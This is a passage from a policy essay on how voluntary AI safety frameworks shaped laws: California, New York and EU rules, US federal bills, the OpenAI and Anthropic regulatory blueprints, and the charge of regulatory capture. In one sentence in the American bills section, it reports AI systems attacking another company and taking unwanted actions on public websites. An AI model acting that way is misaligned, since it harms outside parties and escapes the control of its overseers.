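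Later state laws drew more on California's SB 53 than on company practices. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53, and Illinois followed with SB 315. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports signs of an emerging consensus around laws that require developers to implement and publish safety frameworks, even though the federal government had opposed state regulation. The companies' example was therefore most important for the first state law, because legislators elsewhere could then point to a law that another state had passed.

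### The European Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the serious risks those models pose, but it doesn't explain in detail how. Independent experts drafted a Code of Practice to supply that detail, with developers, civil society groups and others taking part, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. A developer that signs the code's chapter on safety and security commits to writing and following a safety framework.

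Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined. But a company that doesn't sign still has to obey the Act and must find another way to show that it complies. Because the code combines company practice with a legal duty from the start, it is a better model than an agreement with no law behind it.

The causes of the EU's law are simpler than those of California's. EU negotiators agreed on the duties for general-purpose models in December 2023, three months after Anthropic published the first framework. CSIS says the EU had rushed that year to adapt a bill drafted before generative AI became prominent. Europeans saw the law as necessary because these models had arrived. The companies' frameworks later helped fill in its details.

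### The European dispute bodies

The EU's Digital Services Act gives users of online platforms the right to challenge moderation decisions before an outside dispute body certified by a national regulator. One of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, started with a €15 million grant from the Oversight Board's trust, and its chief executive had previously run the board's administration. Ireland's media regulator certified the centre, which began taking disputes about Facebook, TikTok and YouTube in late 2024.

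The Oversight Board is unlikely to have prompted the Act. The European Commission proposed it in December 2020, when the board had been accepting cases for about two months and hadn't decided any. European consumer law had also long provided for settling disputes outside court. The board contributed later, with start-up money and experienced staff.

The Act extended outside review to platforms that had never volunteered for it, including rivals that had ignored Meta's board for years. But the decisions are weaker, because platforms must deal with a dispute body in good faith but don't have to accept its decisions, while Meta has promised to obey the Oversight Board on individual posts.

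The Act also changed who chooses the reviewer. The user picks a certified dispute body, and the platform normally pays most of the fee. This gives the body more reason to please users, unlike Gujarat's auditors under the old rules, because users might avoid a body that usually sided with platforms. That could bias it towards users, but the platform can't reward a friendly body with more cases. A similar arrangement could work for AI if an outsider, such as a hospital or an insurer, could choose a certified evaluator and bill the developer.

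### The American bills

Congress passed little AI legislation in the summer of 2026. Eleven AI bills cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. One of them would have required developers of advanced AI to report incidents and undergo outside audits.

For much of the year the main dispute was over state laws. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, it would override, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considers it the best federal framework proposed by July, but thinks the override is so broad that the draft as written would do more harm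 than good. Obernolte's next bill, the original FRONTIER Act, also aimed to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In September, Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) described a Senate draft that would create a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws.

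By 4 December, none of the three main bills that Hashim and colleagues compare would override stronger state laws, which they call a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. California has meanwhile moved towards stricter rules. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes two bills introduced at the opening of the new legislative session, both sponsored by the state's attorney general. The table compares them with the federal proposals.

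| Proposal | Who checks the developer | Strongest power |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verification organisations | Block dangerous models, but with no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Refuse the approval that every advanced model would need before release |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the company | Block a release, limit how fast capabilities grow and require human oversight of AI research |
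| California AB 1, the ASSURE Act | Evaluators assigned by the state | Suspend a model's training, use or release in an emergency |
| California SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act | Independent verifiers of monthly reports on how developers use their computing power | Limit computing for frontier research and delay internal use of models that automate it |

Voluntary oversight has probably influenced these bills. Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September to give evaluators employee-like access, and the SAFE AI Act, proposed less than three months later, would put government evaluators inside every large developer. After the pledges, a company could no longer easily argue that such access was unworkable. But during the same months there were reports of AI systems attacking another company and taking unwanted actions on public websites, so the pledges were at most one cause among several.

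Proposals for a law became stronger after both the pledges and the accord, which is mild evidence so far against the fear that these would end interest in a law. But proposing a bill is much easier than passing one, and only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican backer, and it has just one. If Congress does nothing in 2027 and members cite the accord as their reason, the fear will have been justified.

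The bills also differ in whether developers could choose their evaluator, which the Gujarat experiment suggests is important. The FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts depend on private verification organisations, so developers could look for a lenient one if the law let them choose. The ASSURE Act prevents this by having the state assign the evaluator. The SAFE AI Act prevents it by using the government's own staff, but the government would then have to compete with developers and evaluators for many of the same few people.

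Any of these laws would take time to come into force. Hashim and colleagues point out that most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt models almost immediately. Voluntary oversight would be most useful during that delay, and evaluators who had already worked inside the labs could then train government evaluators.

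### What developers ask for

In its blueprint of 2 June 2026, OpenAI says that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must decide the rules for AI. It proposes what it calls reverse federalism, in which Congress would adopt the common features of the California, New York and Illinois laws, then stop the states from regulating the same risks. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would evaluate the most capable models before release.

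Khan examined the blueprint line by line for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, and asked what each part would need to work. The biggest worry is that Congress could override state laws in a day, while the evaluations meant to replace them depend on methods nobody has yet developed. There is no agreed way to measure loss of control over an AI system, or how far AI has begun to improve itself. If the override came first, developers could spend years without working state or federal laws. Congress could avoid this by keeping each state rule in force until its federal replacement was operating.

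The evaluation would also be weaker than it sounds, because CAISI couldn't block a release and a developer could go ahead if the agency missed its deadline. Suppose CAISI has 30 days for each model and enough staff to finish one review a month. If five developers submitted models in the same month, four could release theirs unreviewed. The rule's strength would therefore depend on CAISI's budget, which Congress could cut without voting to weaken the rule.

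Other parts of the blueprint would carry the weaknesses of voluntary schemes into law. Companies would write their own safety frameworks and decide what to remove from public reports to protect security and trade secrets. An independent auditor would check each year whether the company had followed its framework, but not whether its reports were complete. Khan suggests giving a regulator the full reports in confidence so that it could check the redactions. Under that arrangement, a regulator could have checked Anthropic's redactions to METR's November report.

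Khan also questions whether private assessors should do the work. Because there are only about five frontier labs, a government team might be faster and more independent than a new industry of auditors. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop its measuring methods with the companies it measures, which is quick but risks regulatory capture. The government could instead acquire the access and expertise to develop them alone, though this would take longer.

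Anthropic published its plan for mandatory outside testing eight days after OpenAI's blueprint. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release, and Amodei wants safeguards against political favouritism in how it uses these powers. A public agency or government-authorised private organisations could do the testing. Anthropic's plan concedes much more than OpenAI's, because a bad test result could keep a product off the market. The plan leaves open who would assign the private testers.

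Microsoft now wants legal limits as well. According to Newsweek, it published a paper calling for government evaluation of advanced models and limits on the most dangerous capabilities. Its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, calls industry standards a good first step but not enough on their own. When several large developers say this in public, legislators have less excuse to treat the companies' voluntary efforts as a reason to wait. The developers could still lobby privately for weaker rules than they ask for in public.

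### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who used to lead AI policy in the Trump administration, thinks requests like Anthropic's are an attempt at regulatory capture. In his view, the company uses fear of AI to get strict rules that only it can easily follow, which eliminates start-ups and open models. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026) reports an argument about this in August, which began when the investor Gavin Baker criticised Anthropic on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts.

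Amodei replied to Baker on X that the effect of regulation depends on its content. He wrote that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down the leading developers and favour smaller ones, and that many of the rules it has supported exempt companies below a certain revenue or level of spending on training. He also wants rules that leave room for open models while addressing their particular risks. Sacks was not persuaded by the post. He compared a new agency to the offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and predicted that models would wait in line for approval while China's developers carried on.

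The exemptions Amodei describes address part of the charge. A start-up with a small model would have no new costs, and a rule that covers only the largest developers would cost Anthropic money too. But the exemptions help less when a company is about to catch up. Khan compares the audits and evaluations in OpenAI's blueprint to a tollbooth at the point where a start-up enters the frontier. Whether these requirements keep competitors out depends on where the threshold lies and who pays for the tests, and the blueprint doesn't settle either.

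Kahn thinks the benefits of safety rules are worth giving big companies some advantage. Large restaurant chains cope with food regulations more easily than small owners do, yet San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants, and diners are better off with the rules. The comparison is a little generous, because opening a restaurant is far cheaper than training a frontier model. AI might end up with only a few competitors even without regulation, but in that case regulation wouldn't be the main reason.

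Sacks worries that an agency would be too hard on Anthropic's rivals. A captured agency can also be too lenient with every company it regulates, and Khan's analysis suggests that this is the bigger danger in OpenAI's plan. An evaluator that can't block a release and relies on the developers for its methods wouldn't keep many rivals out, but it might give all the large developers official approval. Low fees and high thresholds protect small competitors from an overly harsh agency, but protecting everyone else from a lenient one takes public money, independent expertise and a real power to block releases.

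Legislators don't have to decide whether Anthropic's motives are sincere if they set the thresholds, fees and appeals process themselves instead of adopting a company's draft.

### Public deliberation and legislation

No deliberation paid for by an AI company is known to have changed a law. The companies mostly asked how chatbots should behave, which they can change without a legislature, and no legislator had promised to consider the answers.

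Government-sponsored assemblies have done better. In Taiwan, the ministry that Audrey Tang led convened the 447 people who discussed fraudulent advertisements in 2024. That July the legislature passed an anti-fraud law that requires platforms to verify who is behind an advertisement and can make them pay for victims' losses. The government already wanted to act against fraud, so the assembly may have affected the law's content more than whether it passed. Still, officials had to answer the question the participants discussed, and the officials who asked it could propose legislation.

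A developer could get closer to this by paying for an assembly on a question in a pending bill, such as how long a regulator may delay a release, and letting a legislative committee choose the wording and the organisers. The committee would have to agree in advance to hold a hearing on the results. The developer would have to accept that the assembly might recommend a stricter law than the one the developer was lobbying for.
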